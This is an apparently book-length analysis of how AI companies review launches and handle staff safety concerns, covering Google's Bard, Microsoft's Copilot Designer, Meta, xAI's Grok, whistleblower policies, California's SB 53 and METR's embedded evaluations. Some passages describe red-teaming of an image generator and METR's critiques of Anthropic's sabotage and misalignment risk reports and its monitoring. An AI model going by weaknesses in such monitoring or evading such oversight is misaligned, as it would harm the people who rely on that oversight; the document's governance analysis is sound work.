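Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to launch, according to three people cited in The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within days, according to the article, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a range of AI products immediately. He asked Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives who considered the safety of new products.

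Gennai attended a meeting between Walker and the council. In a recording the newspaper reviewed, she summed up Walker's message for her staff: "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

She also prepared her staff for lower standards. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories, and in December she said a product might now launch with 80% or 85% on fairness, meaning freedom from bias, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Child safety still required 100%. A company is entitled to relax a standard, and doing so openly before a review is better than changing the result afterwards. But many of the complaints about Bard had little to do with fairness. Employees who tried it reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February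 one employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the note.

Two people familiar with the process said Gennai also played down the severity of the risks in the reviewers' assessment. She replied that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

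These accounts are partly compatible, because Gennai could have lengthened the list of risks and still deleted the recommendation. Her reply explains why she thought the recommendation didn't belong there. The accounts still disagree about severity, and outsiders would need to compare the two drafts to settle that.

If Gennai's account is right, senior leaders made the decision using a document that no longer included two reviewers' recommendation to stop the launch. The leaders may have known about the objection anyway, given how widely staff were complaining. But without a recommendation, they could easily read a list of risks as things to mention in the disclaimer. Google could easily have avoided the problem by letting Gennai add her own view below the reviewers' and send both.

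The launch was more defensible than the editing. An estimated 100 million people were already using ChatGPT each month, so a limited release of a second unreliable chatbot probably added little danger. Some Google employees also thought Bard was safer than its competitors. Google executives later testified in the US government's antitrust case that the company had tried to be slow and cautious because the technology was dangerous, while the Justice Department argued that it had held AI back to protect its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023). Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, denied that the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft, according to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*. Google may well have been cautious for years and then hurried for four months.

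Bard was reviewed, but many other Google products could launch without consulting Gennai's group. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except for Google Cloud and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

### How Google reviews launches now

Gennai left her group in January 2024, and Google moved 90% of the group's staff to a trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. That April, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving other responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

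In 2026 Google described a more formal process, in which DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases and Google also reviews the launches of applications that use those models. If it works as described, this process closes the gap that voluntary reviews left in 2023, at least for new models.

But Google has since moved many of its analysts away from the laboratory. In August 2026 it emerged that a team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Its members feared they would lose access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and so would not know which questions to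 ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. These details come from Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Google replied that many teams work on safety and that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on its models and products.

A month earlier, OpenAI had moved its safety teams in the opposite direction, which gave its analysts access to the builders but less independence from them. Both companies said the change would give safety staff more influence. Google's analysts are now further from the people who build Gemini, but their new division has other reasons to dislike bad news, since its job includes persuading governments that Google can be trusted. An analyst who finds that a model gives useful advice on nerve agents has to report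 it through a department that lobbies on AI rules. Google's move looks worse to me than OpenAI's, unless the team has kept its access to unreleased models and a place in the Launch Review forum.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones raised the alarm about Microsoft's image generator when it was already public, so he did not need a role in the launch decision. Microsoft had introduced the tool in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator and later renamed it Copilot Designer. By March 2024 it ran on OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3. Jones, a principal software engineering manager who had worked at Microsoft for six years, told the company's board that he worked on red teaming, which means attacking a product to find its weaknesses.

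He found that the tool could produce disturbing images from innocent requests. When he typed only "car accident", some of the pictures included a sexualised woman, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. He also got it to draw demons about to eat an infant, and Darth Vader beside mutilated children. Windows Central reported that CNBC had produced similar images with the same tool.

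Jones reported the problem inside Microsoft in December 2023 and repeatedly asked the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. He wrote that Microsoft "refused that recommendation". He also alleged that its lawyers had blocked his attempts to warn the public, according to Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. He met Senate staff in February 2024. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board to ask for an independent review. He also wrote that day to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator.

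This evidence was much easier to check than the GPT-4o testers' unease, because anyone could type the same two words and look at the result. He was less clear in his public letters about how often the tool went wrong. A sexualised picture in one in five attempts would be a strong reason to withdraw a product that Microsoft marketed to everyone, while one in 5,000 might call for a better filter.

Microsoft could reasonably have decided to improve the filters while people kept using the tool. It seems to have had less reason to resist Jones's more modest requests, which were to disclose the risks and change the app's age rating to show that it was for adults. In March 2024 the app was still rated "E for Everyone" in the Android store. Microsoft would have lost some young users by changing the rating, but the change would have taken very little engineering time.

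Jones's letters got the problem into the press, where Microsoft's customers could read about it, but it is hard to say what else they achieved. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter and declined to comment further, according to Fortune (2024). The public does not know whether the board opened the review he asked for. Jones had gone to every level of the company and then to a regulator, but none of them had to answer him.

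Microsoft once had specialists whose job was to catch such problems earlier. Its Ethics and Society team trained and advised product leaders, but in October 2022 the company moved most of the team to other groups. The few who remained joined the daily meetings of the team building the Bing chatbot, so they had the access that embedding is supposed to provide. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023, about five weeks after the chatbot's launch. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

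Although Microsoft's ethics specialists had regular meetings, three people involved in the work told the newspaper that the specialists could not get answers about the data OpenAI had used to train its systems. Crampton said that key people had access to the data, but those people may not have included the specialists who were asking.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, human reviewers had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before Meta's product teams could release them to billions of people. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Meta expanded the new system during April and May 2025.

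Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to request a human review.

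There is a good case for automating some of these reviews. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, said the change would "simplify decision-making". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, argued that people can do only so much in a given time and that software could reduce duplicated work, though she also wanted humans to check it. If Meta's reviewers had 2,000 hours for 1,000 proposed changes, they could spend two hours on each. If software could safely clear 900 of those changes, they could spend 20 hours on each of the other 100. Safety features also go through review, so a faster process gets them to users sooner.

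Much depends on which reviews Meta automates. The company said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues". But Allyn and Bond reported that it was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

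In the email example, Dan's team skipped the review because it considered the assistant an update to an existing app. A questionnaire would at least have made him describe the product. But if he left out the payments feature, the software would have assessed an assistant that could not pay bills, much as Ruth tested the wrong version. An experienced reviewer might have asked him what was coming next.

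Meta also said it audits the automated decisions. Audits help measure how often the system goes wrong, but they can take a long time to turn up rare mistakes. If 9 of the 900 automated decisions are bad and auditors check a random 5%, they have only about a 37% chance of finding any of the bad ones. Auditors would do better to concentrate on products that children use, or on teams whose earlier answers turned out to be incomplete.

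Outside rules limit how far Meta can go in removing human reviewers. It has had to carry out privacy reviews under a 2012 agreement with the FTC, according to current and former employees. Meta also said in an internal announcement that decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with its Irish headquarters, so some European users may still have human reviewers in cases where Americans no longer do.

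### Companion chatbots for minors

Human reviewers are of limited help if the chief executive disagrees with them. In January 2026, internal messages in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general became public. They indicate that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions, chatbots that can play a friend or a romantic partner. According to Reuters, safety staff had warned that these companions were capable of sexual interactions.

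In early 2024, Meta's safety staff objected to chatbots engaging in romantic role-play with anyone under 18. One employee, Ravi Sinha, urged the company to stop adults creating underage companions, according to Ground News. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned that sexualised conversations might become teenagers' main use of the chatbots. Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams had proposed and favoured the principles of "choice and non-censorship", according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February. He still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*.

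Some staff also wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an exchange in which an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the generative AI group's leaders had pushed back. Appealing to choice is a poor argument against this proposal, because parental controls give families another choice and leave the chatbot unchanged for everyone else.

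Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that New Mexico had relied on selective documents. Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, so readers know his views only from other people's accounts, and a subordinate trying to win an argument may exaggerate how firmly the boss has decided. But the staff wrote these messages to each other during the argument, not years later for a reporter or a jury. A single email from Zuckerberg supporting parental controls in March 2024 would considerably weaken the state's case, and Meta would have every reason to produce it.

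Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions in January 2026, amid criticism in Congress and the week before the messages came out. By then, the safety staff had waited almost two years for something close to what they wanted. New Mexico later won a jury verdict that Meta had broken consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The lawsuit concerned children's safety on Facebook and Instagram in general, so the verdict does not show what the jury thought of the chatbot decision.

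In April 2026, Meta opposed the further protections New Mexico was seeking. It told Fortune (2026) that they would infringe parental rights and that it had introduced 13 safety measures in the past year.

### xAI's safety staff and the Grok images

Meta had a safety team that put forward its own restrictions, but xAI may barely have had a safety team. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent, and some showed children. For most of 2025, only two or three people had handled safety at xAI, according to Washington Post sources cited in The Biggish's *xAI's 2-3 person safety team enabled Grok's deepfake crisis, governments respond*. Three senior staff had left in the weeks before the scandal: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training;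 and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. None gave a reason, according to Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*. Both websites are little known, so the exact numbers and job titles need some caution.

A count of two or three people may also leave out moderators at X, the social network that offers Grok, or engineers who built filters. Even so, that is very few people for a company that was releasing image tools to the public.

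More reviewers would not necessarily have prevented the scandal. The problem was easy to find: Ruth wrote 500 hostile emails by herself, and in about a week one analyst could have asked Grok to undress people in 500 photographs. But xAI's published framework did not define who decides whether to delay a feature, so it is doubtful that anyone there could have delayed this one after finding the problem.

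Former employees blame Elon Musk, who ran the company. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder. *When Guardrails Collapse*, a commentary on the scandal from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites reporting that staff had warned that Grok was not ready for looser controls. If this is right, xAI heard the objection and rejected it, so hiring 20 more analysts would probably have changed little.

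X responded by limiting Grok's image features to paying subscribers. This might deter some users, because payment makes them easier to trace, but it doesn't help the people pictured. The British government called the move "insulting", and officials in several countries asked for tougher action or a temporary ban. xAI nonetheless launched a new video generator, according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*.

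Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that half of xAI's founding team had left by 11 February. They included Jimmy Ba, the research and safety lead, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff*. These departures are weak evidence of a protest about safety, because former staff also complained that xAI was always trying to catch up with its rivals, and several people used money from its merger with SpaceX to start their own companies.

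Devon Kim, who joined xAI in 2024, reportedly alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly asked for stronger safety testing, that his supervisor ignored him, and that xAI later fired him. The account comes from the blog of MindStudio, a software vendor, which is weak support for a serious allegation. If the case goes far enough, it could reveal internal messages, as New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta did.

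### Exclusion, overruling or too few reviewers

| Episode | What went wrong | Evidence on the record | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | Overruling, with the reviewers' advice edited on its way up | Gennai's statements | The recommendation to block the launch, and its removal |
| Microsoft's Copilot Designer | Overruling, after the launch | Jones's signed letters | Very little |
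| Meta's automated reviews | Exclusion by default for most changes | Internal documents, Protti's post and Krieger's criticism | The bleakest predictions of harm |
| Meta's companion chatbots | Overruling | Messages filed in court, some from named staff | Little, though some of the employees quoted are unnamed |
| xAI's Grok images | Too few reviewers, and probably overruling | Departures without stated reasons | The size of the team and Musk's instructions |

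The Bard account rests partly on a named source. Gennai confirmed that she had changed the assessment and that Google launched Bard after her team's review, so the account relies on unnamed sources mainly for what she removed. The New York Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, and Bloomberg spoke to 18 from Google. Some people may have spoken to both, so the two investigations don't necessarily confirm each other.

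Jones made all his claims under his own name, but he is the only source for the claims that Microsoft refused his recommendation and that its lawyers silenced him. The Meta messages are stronger evidence because several people wrote them during the dispute, although the state's lawyers chose which ones to file.

The evidence on xAI is the weakest, partly because an understaffed company leaves fewer records of its other failures. A company with three analysts produces far fewer test reports, recommendations and angry messages that a court can later obtain than a company with 50. If nobody had time to assess a feature, there may be no objection to find.

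## How employees can take a concern further: company channels, laws and outside assessors

Shane Jones took his warning about Microsoft's image generator to his managers, the board and a federal regulator, and none of them had to answer him. OpenAI and Anthropic have let in outside assessors and now have written procedures for such warnings, which California requires of the largest developers. An analyst who loses an argument about a launch now has more places to take it than in 2024. But most of them handle rule violations, and a company can make a bad launch decision without breaking any rules.

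### One report at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) (2026), requires Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the danger from the models it has released. A companion document, the noncompliance policy, explains what staff can do if they think the company has broken the RSP. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic released a new version of the noncompliance policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March.

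Suppose Ruth works at Anthropic and notices that a Risk Report leaves out a test that went badly. She can't tell whether this is a breach, a mistake or a reasonable editorial choice. The February version lets her ask about it informally. This is a sensible addition, because many such worries have an innocent explanation, and people will often stay silent if their only other option is to formally accuse their colleagues. But an informal talk does not start an investigation, so if the person she talks to wrongly reassures her, the matter ends there unless she takes it further.

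She can then file a formal report, under her own name or anonymously. The Responsible Scaling Officer or another leader investigates it. The board receives an update every quarter and must hear promptly about any material risk the investigation confirms.

This timetable could be too slow if a launch is close. If Ruth files her report the day after a quarterly update, the directors might not get another update on such reports for almost three months. They will hear sooner only if the investigator decides that she is right and that the risk is material. An investigator who works slowly, or who thinks the missing test was unimportant, could leave the board uninformed until after the launch without breaking the policy.

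It also matters who investigates. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer shared the launch decision with the chief executive, so Ruth might be asking the officer to investigate a decision the officer had helped make. Another leader would have less reason to defend the decision, but may also have wanted the launch.

Anthropic forbids retaliation against people who make reports, and one of its examples of retaliation is "keeping you out of important meetings". This is useful to a risk analyst because a manager can punish her by not inviting her to meetings, without touching her pay. However, it protects her only after she has made a report. If her manager had never invited her to launch meetings, the exclusion isn't retaliation, and she can complain about it under the anti-retaliation policy only if the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required her to be there.

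The policy's narrow scope is a bigger limitation, because it covers only breaches of the RSP. A launch that is unwise but permitted falls outside it. The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP probably made breaches rarer. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that the company had moved from strict red lines to a relative approach to safety. An employee would find it much harder to show that the company weighed a risk badly than that it crossed a fixed line. Some breaches would still be clear enough, such as knowingly putting misleading material in a Risk Report or going ahead without an approval that the RSP requires.

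Anthropic published an earlier version of the policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company staff on raising concerns, pointed out that this version was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic covered lawbreaking and other misconduct in separate policies that it had not published. Employees and board members could report anonymously through NAVEX, a reporting service, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators could too. The February version added reporting channels and the informal route, but it still applies only to the RSP.

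### OpenAI's wider channel

OpenAI accepts a much broader range of complaints. Its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), revised on 12 January, lets staff report any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, other people or society. The company's examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, weak protection against known misuse, and gaps in "launch processes". In its present form, this channel would have been open to the testers who thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt off in 2025, and to Ruth with her 10 hostile emails.

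OpenAI gives safety concerns a review, which is less than an investigation. It investigates misconduct such as fraud, harassment and intentional violations of its AI safety policies. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and reports to a manager. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In a review, the Compliance team consults experts on the subject. It may then escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it may conclude that the decision was properly made. OpenAI sets no deadline for the review, but Compliance will tell the employee who raised the concern when it has finished.

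The review is meant to establish whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. This is a good test of whether an analyst was shut out. If Ruth had tested a version of the assistant without payments, Compliance could discover that the vice president had relied on the wrong test and send the decision back to him. But if he had read the right report, questioned Ruth for an hour and launched anyway, Compliance would find that the right person had decided with enough information, and her complaint would fail however good her reasons were. OpenAI warns staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, and that not every concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction.

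Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the investigator has to establish whether the company broke the RSP. Being left out of the decision would not be enough for Ruth's complaint to succeed unless the RSP required Anthropic to consult her. If the launch itself broke the RSP, her complaint could succeed even if Anthropic had heard and overruled her.

At OpenAI, the kind of inquiry also depends on intent. The company counts an intentional violation of its Preparedness Framework as misconduct and lists other noncompliance as a safety concern. Employees who discover that someone skipped a required test will rarely know before an investigation whether it was deliberate.

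AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leaders 13 recommendations for improving the old policy and found that the new version addressed eight of them significantly or in part. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies.

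AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance was from OpenAI's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. The policy also offers employees who disagree with the outcome no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. An employee who thinks the executives are the problem therefore has to persuade a team inside management to pass the complaint to the board.

### What the law requires

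California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and tell its officers and directors about reports and its responses at least every quarter. The act also forbids retaliation against those employees for taking such concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager.

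| | Anthropic's noncompliance policy | OpenAI's process for safety concerns | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person can report | A suspected breach of the RSP | Any good-faith worry that a product could do harm | A breach of the act, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| What follows | An investigation, if the report is formal | A review of who decided and what they knew | An investigation, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
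| When directors hear | Every quarter, and promptly if the investigator confirms a material risk | When Compliance decides to escalate | At least every quarter |

According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy meets the act's core requirements but lacks a commitment to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports. It also lacks a commitment to annual notices telling staff of their rights, or to a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report a concern can't tell from the policy.

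SB 53 protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth would probably qualify as a risk analyst if she worked on such risks. The billing engineer who noticed that the assistant could make payments probably would not, although California's general labour law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. OpenAI does not restrict who can use its anonymous channel. AIWI takes this as a sign that the company treats everyone as covered, but being allowed to use the channel does not give the engineer SB 53's legal protection.

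The danger must also be on the scale of the disasters described in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). A chatbot that flatters people or an assistant that leaks bank statements would not qualify.

A company can widen its staff's protection by making firmer commitments in its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so an analyst who reports a breach of the framework is also reporting a breach of the act. Phrases such as "may consider", which are common in these frameworks, leave her with no clear breach to report.

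New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, starting in January 2027. It has no whistleblower provisions like California's, so staff in New York rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

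The EU's whistleblower directive covers many more people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and volunteers, according to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy. The directive is about breaches of EU law, so it would not help someone who merely thought a lawful launch was foolish. It also protects people who go to the press if they reported internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if they fear that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

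An OpenAI employee in Dublin who reported a breach of the EU's AI Act and heard nothing back might be able to go to a newspaper lawfully. A colleague in San Francisco would have much weaker legal protection, because California's SB 53 protects covered employees who go to the authorities or to people inside the company, but not those who go to reporters.

Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by late January 2026, when AIWI published its assessment. The bill is meant to cover some safety concerns that may not fall under any existing American whistleblower law, especially outside California. The Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial regulation, is of limited use because the Supreme Court has ruled that its protection against retaliation does not cover people who report a concern inside their company but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American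 financial regulator.

AIWI advises people with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before they escalate. A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, and its lawyers work for the company. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues on retaliation cases under federal law. In more than nine out of ten, the employee had reported the problem inside the company. That share depends on how many whistleblowers report internally, so it doesn't by itself show that going straight to a regulator is safer. If 95 out of 100 whistleblowers went to their company first, they would make up about 95% of the retaliation cases even if both routes were equally dangerous.

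### Leaving, and speaking out

Until May 2024, a risk analyst leaving OpenAI could have had to give up a lot of money to keep the right to criticise a rushed launch. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* cites a Vox investigation, which reported that the company barred former employees from criticising it for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

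AIWI records that after the Vox report, OpenAI removed these terms from future contracts and released former employees from them, except those it had also promised not to criticise. Anthropic dropped similar terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against people raising safety concerns.

On 4 June 2024, a group of current and former AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. They asked the companies not to retaliate against people who criticised them over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns. They wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. That focus is still the main weakness of the protections available to risk analysts, though SB 53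 now covers some catastrophic dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, both of which were very new. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, and the committee was about a week old.

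In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. They claimed that staff could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cites The Washington Post. AIWI notes that it is not publicly known whether the SEC took direct action. OpenAI's current policy allows staff to go to regulators without telling the company first.

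OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Its research would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments, but the rule also limits what the public can learn about a launch. A former analyst can now say on television that a launch was reckless, but she may not be able to show the test results that would prove it.

Confidentiality was also central to OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in 2026. Bot Mutiny cites a Wall Street Journal report that they were dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The three gave their own account in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies.

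A fair judgment of this dispute would depend heavily on who received the information. OpenAI's policy protects reports to public authorities but treats leaks to the media and other unauthorised disclosures to third parties as misconduct. The company should not be able to punish an analyst for sending a worrying test result to California's attorney general, but it has good grounds to dismiss her if she sends the same file to a friend at a rival laboratory, even out of concern for safety. Even a justified dismissal can frighten other safety staff if they don't see the evidence for it, because they can't tell whether their own conversations would count as misconduct.

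Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

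Some senior people at Anthropic therefore already believed the danger was serious, so Coxon did not need a reporting channel to tell them. The disagreement was about whether the company should keep building anyway. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had told Time that stopping would not "actually help anyone", and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". An employee who rejects that argument has no breach to report and no missing information to supply. Resigning is one of the few options left, but it means giving up whatever influence the person had inside the company.

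### Assessors with desks inside the companies

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside. Both companies have since let outsiders examine their work more closely. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

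Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

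Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require some redactions. METR may say when Anthropic has used this power and whether a finding depends heavily on the missing material. This right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can give the conclusion less weight. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but they have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

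OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. When a launch is being decided, a delay could do more damage than a redaction. If an assessor finds a problem on 1 May but publishes it on 1 July, a launch planned for 20 May goes ahead before customers or regulators hear of it.

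Gyges thinks METR is no real check on Anthropic, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

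All three objections have some merit. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not the social one. As for staffing, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly six months' work for one person, enough to examine one question closely but not to watch every launch.

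Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is probably the most serious of the three problems. METR has no decision-making power, and a company that dislikes its findings could decline to renew its access, although doing so would now be embarrassing. Anthropic has given up a little control over who reviews it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses.

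Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, raised a different difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). An auditor checks definite claims against an agreed standard, but AI companies do not make structured claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Evaluators therefore have to use their own judgment, and if the evidence stays private, other researchers can't learn from it or correct it. On this view, publishing more of the evidence would be better than appointing more people to look at it in private. Anthropic would answer that some of the evidence would help its competitors move faster, which would harm safety as well as Anthropic.

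An embedded assessor could also hear from analysts the company has ignored, since METR interviews staff. But Amodei did not list receiving analysts' complaints among the evaluators' duties. Analysts who want an assessor to examine a particular launch still have to hope it falls within the assessor's remit.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for almost a year before its staff began working inside the company. In October 2025 it published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, after Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In early 2026 it reviewed two successive versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version along the lines of the second.

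METR disagreed with Anthropic more clearly in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After examining the argument and additional private material, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. But a company that relies on poor arguments when it launches models will eventually be wrong.

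METR was similarly critical in October 2026, when it reviewed an Anthropic report claiming little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

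The most precise disagreement was about speed. Anthropic's RSP contains a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, because dangerous abilities could then arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

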